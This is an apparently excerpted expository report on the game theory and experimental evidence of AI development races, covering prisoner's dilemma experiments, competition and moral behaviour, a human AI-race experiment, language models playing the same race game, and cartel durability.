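Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan both find that more firms make the race more dangerous, but the first model spreads the same resources over more firms, while each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. With two labs instead of three, Gan's racing labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four, those figures are 95 and 81 per cent. This assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, labs may respond by doing less research, but the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

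Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about races with many firms, provided that every firm immediately sees when another stops. The last firm still racing would stop once the danger was great enough. The firm before it foresees this and stops too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. This backward induction is as fragile here as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race game from two companies to several, so researchers can test such predictions on people.

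The models' conclusions about openness conflict less than they seem to, because the models concern different information. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams learn how close their rivals are, which can make them desperate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival has sped up, which deters cheating. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals how capable its models were.

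Gan considers a third kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and any lab that speeds up brings the shared danger closer for itself as well as the others. The labs slow down to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave some research private. They also help foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

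The models conflict more seriously over what a company can achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a company's value. With the prize Gan assumes, rivals would not react to a small cut by one lab. They would slow down if the prize were larger and speed up if it were smaller.

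Neither result accounts for delayed retaliation. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so nobody can punish a lab that breaks a promise. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can respond immediately, which is why a promise to pace may hold there without a government to enforce it. Real companies are somewhere in between. They can move computing power to a different use within months, but they may not know for months that a rival has done so. In an 18-month takeoff, a six-month delay would use up a third of the time in which a threat to retaliate could matter.

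## Laboratory experiments on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The models of AI races assume that players care only about their own payoffs and reason correctly about their rivals. Experimenters have tested both assumptions since January 1950 by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma. Many people cooperate when defecting would earn them more, and many others defect in repeated games where cooperating could have earned them more.

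### A hundred rounds at RAND

Flood and Dresher asked two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, to play 100 rounds for small change. The payoffs, in cents, favoured Williams.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defection is dominant for both players. If both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. According to Roth, Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Those totals are possible only if both cooperated in exactly 60 of the 100 rounds and Alchian exploited Williams in ten more rounds than Williams exploited him.

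The players wrote comments during the game. Williams quickly saw that both could gain by cooperating, and he punished Alchian for defecting. "He's crazy," Williams wrote. "I'll teach him the hard way." Alchian thought a fair result would give them about the same total, so he defected from time to time and complained that Williams would not share. His motive was fairness, rather than fear or ordinary temptation. A laggard in an AI race might similarly complain about an agreement that preserved the leader's advantage.

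Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not generally play Nash equilibria. Nash replied that the 100 rounds were really one long game, but he was also struck by how much money the two men had failed to collect, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." He suggested rotating the players and hiding all moves until the end. Experimenters who want to study single rounds now often match people with a new stranger each round.

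### Trust, suspicion and talk

Morton Deutsch, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described his work as the first attempt to study trust experimentally. In *Trust and suspicion* (Deutsch, 1958), he told some players to care about their partner's winnings as well as their own, some to care only about their own, and others to try to beat their partner. He also varied whether they could communicate. Players told to care about both sets of winnings cooperated most, and those told to beat their partner cooperated least. Communication increased cooperation most among players told to care only about their own winnings.

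Other psychologists adopted his terms. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues treat cooperating as a display of trust and defecting as a display of suspicion. This interpretation suits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, where trust gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. Experiments by Deutsch and others soon showed that self-interested or competitive players would exploit someone who cooperated unconditionally.

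Early researchers disagreed about how much people cooperate when the game is repeated. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found more cooperation than other experiments of the time had, and attributed the discrepancy to the different techniques used by economists and psychologists.

Researchers agree much more about the effect of communication. Meta-analyses by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010), which pool the results of earlier studies, both found that people cooperate more when they can communicate. Balliet found a larger effect for face-to-face discussion than for written messages. A promise does not change the payoffs of a one-shot dilemma, so players who cared only about money would ignore it.

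The form of communication also affects cooperation. Bochet, Page and Putterman's *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* found that an anonymous chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, while exchanging proposed contributions as bare numbers had no overall effect. Cooper and Kühn's *Communication and Cooperation* found that when players could send only a small set of messages, more rounds of messaging did not increase cooperation. A company's published statement that it would slow down if others did is more like one of these limited messages than a conversation.

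### Tit for tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for the strategy that earns the most, rather than the one people use. He ran a tournament between computer programs written by 14 game theorists, then a second with 62 entries. In the second, each game had a 99.65 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) introduced the tournaments to a wide audience.

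Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, so its success in a tournament depends on which other programs take part. Suppose ten programs all play one another for ten rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Programs in the tournament | Total for each tit for tat | Total for each constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tit for tat, 9 constant defectors | 81 | 94 |
| 2 tit for tat, 8 constant defectors | 102 | 98 |
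| 2 tit for tat, 2 constant defectors, 6 constant cooperators | 228 | 338 |

Tit for tat loses the first round to every defector. Two tit-for-tat programs can make up for this by cooperating with each other, but defectors score higher when many programs never retaliate.

Mistakes also greatly lower tit-for-tat players' scores. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting. If both are equally prone to accidents and the game never ends, their long-run average is only 2.25, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin, however rare the accidents are.

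Later computer simulations favoured a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that few people play this way. Constant defection, the grim strategy and tit for tat together accounted for most players in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which they report strategies. Very few people cooperated unconditionally.

### Learning from repeated games

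Theory predicts more cooperation when another round is more likely, but the first experiments found only a modest effect. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan raised the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent, and first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent. Their players had little chance to learn, because they played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

In later experiments, people played many repeated games under the same conditions, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette used first-round choices from these experiments to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. Those payoffs are equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The second column of the table shows how much trust a player needs to cooperate if the only choices are the grim strategy and constant defection.

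| Chance of another round | Trust needed | Cooperation in 1st game | In 7th game | In 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | No amount is enough | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With experience, people learned to defect in games where cooperation could not be in their interest and to cooperate in games where it needed little trust. In games between those extremes, about half cooperated, no matter how much experience they had.

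In experiments where a 50 per cent chance that their partner would cooperate was enough to make cooperating worthwhile, 56 per cent of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game. In the other experiments, only 16 per cent did. When cooperation could be an equilibrium but a 50 per cent chance was not enough to make it worthwhile, people cooperated about as rarely as in a one-shot game.

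A larger loss from cooperating alone can greatly reduce cooperation even when temptation barely changes. In two of the experiments, the chance of another round was 87.5 per cent. With payoffs rescaled so that R is 3 and P is 1, T was 3.7 in the first and 4 in the second, but S was 0.3 in the first and −6 in the second. The trust needed was 5 per cent in the first and 35 per cent in the second. By the seventh game, 86 per cent of players in the first experiment cooperated in the opening round, compared with only about a third in the second. This is good evidence that distrust can prevent cooperation between patient players, although different researchers ran the two experiments and the second had only 20 players.

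People also carry their experience over to strangers. If a player's last partner had opened by cooperating, the player was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, even though the next partner was usually somebody else. If the last game had run for 15 rounds instead of five, the likelihood rose by another six points. A few early encounters could therefore determine whether a group that starts near the trust threshold settles into cooperation or defection.

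Confusion, as well as distrust, probably causes some of the defection in ordinary experiments. When people played against a computer that they knew would follow the grim strategy, most still made choices that could only lose them money.

### Temptation and fear in a single round

Some people cooperate even in a single round with a stranger. In Sally's meta-analysis of 37 studies, which covers both single-round and repeated games, cooperation averaged 47 per cent and ranged from 5 to 97 per cent. Several groups of researchers have studied whether temptation or fear explains more of this variation, and they disagree.

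Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, kept R and P fixed and varied T and S between high and low values across four one-shot games. Both temptation and fear helped predict whether people cooperated, and temptation had the larger effect. People who had earlier coordinated on the best outcome in a different game were also more likely to cooperate.

In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and came to a different conclusion. The risk of cooperating alone best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while the temptation to defect best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. In an article for LSE, Mengel added that these effects did not weaken as people gained experience.

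Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that the result for one-shot games depends on which games are included. Of the 73 games in Mengel's data, only 36 had T > R > P > S and also gave players no reason to take turns exploiting each other. Among those 36, neither temptation nor fear had a statistically significant effect, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

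They then ran their own experiments with 1,993 people. The main two used eight games to vary one incentive at a time: the risk of cooperating alone, the temptation to defect, or the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Students in Nottingham and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website played all eight games, and a larger group of online workers played one game each. The table gives average cooperation when each incentive was low and when it was high.

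| Incentive, low → high | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cooperating alone | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |
| Temptation to defect | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Gain from mutual cooperation | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |

The risk of cooperating alone did not significantly affect cooperation in any group. The temptation to defect affected only people who saw several games and could compare them. The gain from mutual cooperation affected all three groups, though it should not affect players who want only money for themselves.

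These results are weak evidence against fear as a motive in an AI race, because players in the experiments risked little. A player who cooperated alone still earned something. Cooperation was far lower in the repeated game with S = −6, where the loss from cooperating alone was much larger.

The usual way of testing for fear may also miss it. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* re-examines an experiment that removed temptation for both players to see whether fear alone would make women defect. The experiment found no such effect, but if neither player is tempted, neither has much reason to fear the other. When the game was changed so that only one player had a reason to exploit the other, the results supported the fear hypothesis, and players' expectations of their partners helped explain the difference between men and women. A cautious AI company is in a similar position to the untempted player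 if it believes that its rival thinks the risks are small.

Gächter and colleagues also asked people how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the experiment where each person played only one game, people who were certain their partner would cooperate were about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than people who were certain their partner would defect.

Many people therefore seem to treat a prisoner's dilemma in money as a stag hunt. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player would feel guilt as bad as losing 3 points after exploiting a cooperator. This lowers T from 5 to 2, so the player should cooperate if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. However, choices may also partly shape beliefs, since people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them.

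A quarter of the students and 17 per cent of the online workers defected in all eight games, while 8 per cent of the students and 13 per cent of the online workers always cooperated. The rest cooperated in some games and defected in others. Reassurance could influence many of them, but it would probably not sway the constant defectors.

### What the name of a game changes

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had American students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, with the same payoffs. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one third in the "Wall Street Game". People who knew the students had judged which of them were likely to cooperate, but these judgments did not predict who did. The name also affected cooperation in a second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

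The game's name apparently affects cooperation by changing what players expect of each other rather than what they want. A later experiment again found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when players moved in turn or when only one of them could choose a move. If the word "community" simply made people kinder, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too.

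Other researchers have had mixed results when varying the game's name. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions to a repeated game when it was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community", the opposite of the original finding. The difference again disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs. A name can evidently raise or lower trust, but it is hard to predict which. Talk of an AI "race" might likewise make companies expect less restraint from one another, though they have far more information than a name on which to base their expectations.

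### From students to companies and states

Most of these experiments involve small sums of money. Gächter and colleagues paid the Nottingham students £4.79 on average, though they cite studies of related games in which higher stakes made little difference. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, finalists chose whether to split or steal a prize that was often worth thousands of pounds. If both stole, neither got anything, so a player who expected the other to steal lost nothing by splitting. The only monetary reason to steal was the temptation to take the whole prize. About half the finalists chose to split, though they could talk beforehand and knew that viewers would see their choice. Even these stakes are far smaller than a company's survival or a country's defence.

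Experiments on students probably underestimate how cooperative people are. The online workers cooperated in an average of 3.9 of the eight games, and the students in 3.0. When economists in Germany had prison inmates play the game, the inmates cooperated more than students did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (2013). But the leaders of AI companies are not a random sample of the public either, so findings about the public may not apply to them.

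A larger difference is that laboratory players know the payoffs. In the main experiments by Gächter and colleagues, players had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before making each choice. AI companies and governments disagree about the risks, so they may not agree on which game they are playing.

Players in repeated games also learned mostly by playing the whole game again with somebody new. A race to AGI may happen only once, so the estimates for the first game may be a better guide to it than those for the fifteenth. In the first game, a much higher chance of another round raised cooperation only from 49 to 62 per cent.

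Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can retaliate. In a Californian experiment, pairs of players who could change their moves at any time during a one-minute game typically both cooperated for about 90 per cent of it. When the experimenters divided the minute into eight rounds, pairs cooperated less than half as much. This supports Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that firms can pace themselves if they see and answer each other's moves quickly. AI companies, however, react far more slowly than these players did.

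The members of a company or state may not all want the same things. Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, had groups compete in a repeated game where each member decided whether to contribute to the group's effort. When members could not talk to one another, they gradually learned that taking part was not worthwhile, and the groups competed less without agreeing to a truce. This pattern changed when members could talk within their own group. A meta-analysis also found that trust predicts cooperation less well between groups than between individuals. Trust between two chief executives may therefore do less to slow their companies down than experiments on pairs of people suggest.

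## Experiments on whether competition makes people less cooperative

Many people play a prisoner's dilemma with monetary payoffs as if it were a stag hunt, perhaps because they would feel bad about exploiting a partner who cooperates. If competing makes people care less about others, it could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma for them, even with the same money at stake. This differs from Shleifer's theory, in which owners keep their values but can no longer afford to act on them. Most experiments on the subject involve ordinary markets and contests, but in a recent one people took part in a simplified AI race.

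### Mice, markets and repetition

For "Morals and Markets", a 2013 article in *Science*, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died anyway. Falk and Szech bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

In one version, 124 people each chose once between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46 per cent took the money. In another, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. The mouse died if they agreed, and 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. A third version put seven buyers and nine sellers in one market, where the figure was 76 per cent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

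A University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), gives Falk's explanation that people in a large market can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." This was partly true in the third version, where at least two of the nine sellers had to go without a trade, so one seller's refusal could leave the sale to another. But sellers were almost as willing to trade in the version with one seller and one buyer, where refusing always saved the mouse, so the excuse can explain little of the rise from 46 to 72 per cent.

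Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, also point out that the people who chose alone did so only once. The sellers who bargained with a single buyer had ten rounds, and they counted as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any of them.

Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Students in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs with a partner or let the researchers give a charity 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market versions, the two partners had three minutes to agree on a split, and if they agreed, there was no donation. In the other versions, one partner decided for both. The table shows how many deciders or bargainers were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

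| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right figures reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But with the number of rounds held constant, bargaining made no significant difference.

Some of the increase over ten rounds comes from judging people by their most selfish choice. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead, the ten-round figures fell to 57 per cent both with and without bargaining, still higher than in a single round. About 40 per cent of the people who decided alone ten times never changed their price, and they were no more selfish than those who decided once. The others switched between stricter and looser standards. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have seemed to excuse a selfish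 one in another, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

Repetition can help rivals cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but it did not protect the leprosy patients, who could not punish anyone. In both studies the two traders had to cooperate to do the harm, like firms that fix prices at their customers' expense. The studies are therefore much better evidence of how people treat outsiders when there is money to be made than of how rivals treat each other.

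### Forty-five experiments on one question

A single experiment is weak evidence for a general claim about competition, because another reasonable design might produce a different result. To measure how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams around the world to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). They picked 50 of the 95 proposals at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. Within each experiment, some people competed and others did not.

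In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, which they could inflate. Everyone earned 10 pence for each reported answer, and those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, the best of 25 people at a dull computer task won £10, and everybody then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, people could win symbolic medals for encoding words as numbers, and could then pay a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

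On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way. This effect is so small that a randomly chosen non-competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen competitor only about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

The effect of competition varied widely between designs. Seven of the 45 experiments found at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two that it made them behave better, and the other 36 found no clear effect. After allowing for chance, the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten such designs. Design quality does not seem to explain the differences, since the quality scores that teams gave one another's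 proposals did not predict the results.

In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a person win, as inflating a puzzle score did, so competition gave people an extra reason to behave badly. In the other 19, such as the one with the charity donation, winning did not depend on moral behaviour, so any effect had to come from a change in people's attitudes or mood. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in competition's effect between the two sets of designs, though they had too few experiments to detect a modest one.

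These results count against the idea that a little competition reliably makes people worse. But they are a poor test of Shleifer's theory or Marx's, because the participants competed briefly against strangers for small prizes, with no livelihoods at stake. A mill owner who had to copy his rivals or close stood to lose much more from restraint than anyone in these experiments.

### Competition that builds trust

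Evidence from outside the laboratory often suggests the opposite. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 populations around the world play games that involved sharing money with anonymous strangers. They measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of its food that people bought rather than produced. People in communities that bought more of their food tended to share more fairly.

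The pattern holds across 24 societies from Siberia to New Guinea in this and a related project, according to the review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*. It remains after accounting for income, wealth, education and community size, and even when nobody can punish an unfair offer. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* describes one comparison of small communities in which a rural American community was the most generous and trusting.

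This is a correlation. Markets may make people treat strangers more fairly, but they may also spread more easily among people who already do. A later study of 57 Ethiopian communities makes it less likely that fair-minded people had simply moved closer to markets, because customary rights tied the inhabitants to their land.

Buying food from strangers is also different from competing with them. The economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele studied competition more directly and found more trust where firms compete harder. A possible reason is that a firm with strong rivals needs its employees to work well together. The experiment in *Between-group competition and human cooperation* supports this explanation. When groups playing a public goods game also competed with one another, members contributed far more and earned more on average, even when the groups changed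 after every round.

*The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014) reports an experiment in which acquaintances played an investment game, which measures how much people entrust to a partner and how much they return. People competing for money against members of their own group trusted others more than people who were not competing, but were less trustworthy themselves. This suggests that competition may increase the temptation to exploit others more than it creates distrust.

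Competition between sellers can also reward honesty. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews experiments in which competition largely removed problems of trust, as long as people had at least a little information about a potential partner's past behaviour and so could switch to someone more reliable. An AI company's customers can do the same, but the company cannot replace an untrustworthy rival with a better one. And if competition makes each company's staff more willing to work for the company's common good, it may help the companies race faster.

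### An AI race between people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied this question with a game modelled on an AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 participants. Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The choices had these payoffs, in points:

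| One round | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. If both players develop unsafely, they also get 2 each, more than the 1 each they would get if both developed safely, so a single round is a deadlock and not a prisoner's dilemma.

A safe choice moves a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average is nine. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, or both get 50 if they are level. The only risk comes after the race, when a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner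 chose unsafe. Different pairs played with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Two players who are always safe can each expect 50 + 9 = 59 points. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 50 + 18 = 68 points, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent this is 61.2, so two unsafe players can still expect more points than two safe ones. The next table treats the whole race as one choice between always being safe and always being unsafe.

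| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

On this simplified view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, a range the experiment did not test.

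Being unsafe was more tempting than the table suggests, because players could switch between safe and unsafe in any round. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and the rival is safe in all nine rounds. A player who is unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with less than a 7 per cent chance of a setback. That is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. A player who is always safe is therefore easy to exploit, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

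Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they raced. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time.

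Players who worked out the payoffs should have behaved very differently at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, since the trust needed to play safe falls from 68 to 3 per cent. They behaved no differently, which is a reason to be cautious about models of AI races that assume people make such calculations. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which more profitable strategies spread through a population. With their standard settings, it predicts unsafe play close to 100 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and close to zero at 90. Its predictions came closer to the players' behaviour only when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour to the model.

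They then looked for other patterns in the data. Such analyses are less reliable than tests registered in advance, because researchers who look for enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that unsafe choices followed a rival's unsafe choices. For a player who had just been safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe.

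Even this finding depends on the method. In another analysis in the same paper, which lets the general level of unsafe play differ between pairs, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players happened to be reckless.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to be unsafe.

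Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules suggest another explanation. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose has a reason to develop unsafely even without fear, because it brings a higher payoff at no risk. Staying behind on purpose can even earn a player more points. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and can expect 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start.

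The largest difference between the experiment and the catastrophes that AI companies warn about is that a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who won unsafely. A catastrophe that harmed everyone would give a trailing company some reason to be careful, so the experiment may exaggerate how reckless such a company would be. It may also exaggerate how careful the leader would be, because a real developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. The stakes were also small, as the prize was worth £2.

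Either temptation or distrust could explain why players copy unsafe moves. A player who answers an unsafe move with another may be afraid of losing, may be punishing the rival, as in tit for tat, or may have planned to be unsafe anyway. An experimenter could separate temptation from distrust by holding one player to a promise to be safe for the whole race and seeing whether the other still played unsafe to win the prize.

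### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, compared how people and seven language models play the same game. The models were two small ones from OpenAI, three from Google's Gemini Flash series, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each played against copies of itself.

In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. The next table shows how people and five of the models responded to different levels of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

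| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, as expected from the payoffs, while the OpenAI models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, from unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was low to unsafe in almost none when it was high.

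An AI model can be unsafe about as often as people and still play quite differently. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe 54 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, close to the figure for people. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano.

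People also varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people. All of Claude Opus 5's games, and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, fell into two patterns, both of which began with a safe move from each side. Simulating rival companies with copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the disagreement that makes real rivals hard to predict.

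Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although some theoretical models predict that more rivals make a race more dangerous. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more rivals.

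Instructions had a far larger effect. The researchers told some models that the executive running their company was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk barely predicted their choices.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model than Claude Opus 5. Qwen answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of questions that required updating the state of the race after a move, and 17 per cent of questions about expected payoffs. Telling the same game as a different story changed how often Qwen chose unsafe development by up to 34 percentage points.

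## What the record of other industries shows

For more than a century, firms have tried to agree among themselves on higher prices, less advertising and safer plants. Some of these agreements lasted decades and others collapsed within months.

### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Its members are usually in a prisoner's dilemma, since each could earn more by secretly undercutting the rest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that this temptation would generally destroy cartels. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of hundreds of cartels and found that many survive despite this temptation.

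Cartels last about five years on average, but many break up within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and a few last for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer refused to raise its prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down. Five years is not especially short for a business, since about 62 per cent of new entrants to American industries between 1963 and 1982 were gone within five years.

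Many of the older international cartels were legal, but their members could not rely on a court to enforce the terms. They had to watch and punish one another, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Levenstein and Suslow looked at case studies of 19 industries to see what ended 50 periods of cooperation.

| Main cause of breakdown | Share of cartel periods |
|---|---|
| New competitors | Just over a third |
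| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | Just over 10% |
| Cheating | Less than 10% |

Cheating seems to have played a bigger role in four other samples of 23 to 71 cartel periods each. In those samples, 24 to 59 per cent of cartels ended through internal conflict, but the figures combine secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares.

Cheating ended few of the cartels in the 19 industries, partly because members worked hard to prevent it. In the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995, senior executives set the terms and junior ones exchanged sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had fallen short of its own. This removed the gain from cheating without a price war. The American sugar refiners' trade association heard accusations of cheating much as a court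 would. When a violation was proven, the refiners usually ignored it or matched it. Successful cartels seldom punish cheats as harshly as the grim strategy requires.

In theory, cooperation is harder with more firms. If n equal firms share an industry's profit, each gets 1/n of it in every round. A cheat can take all of it once, after which competition reduces everybody's profit to nothing. Cooperating is better only if

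(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

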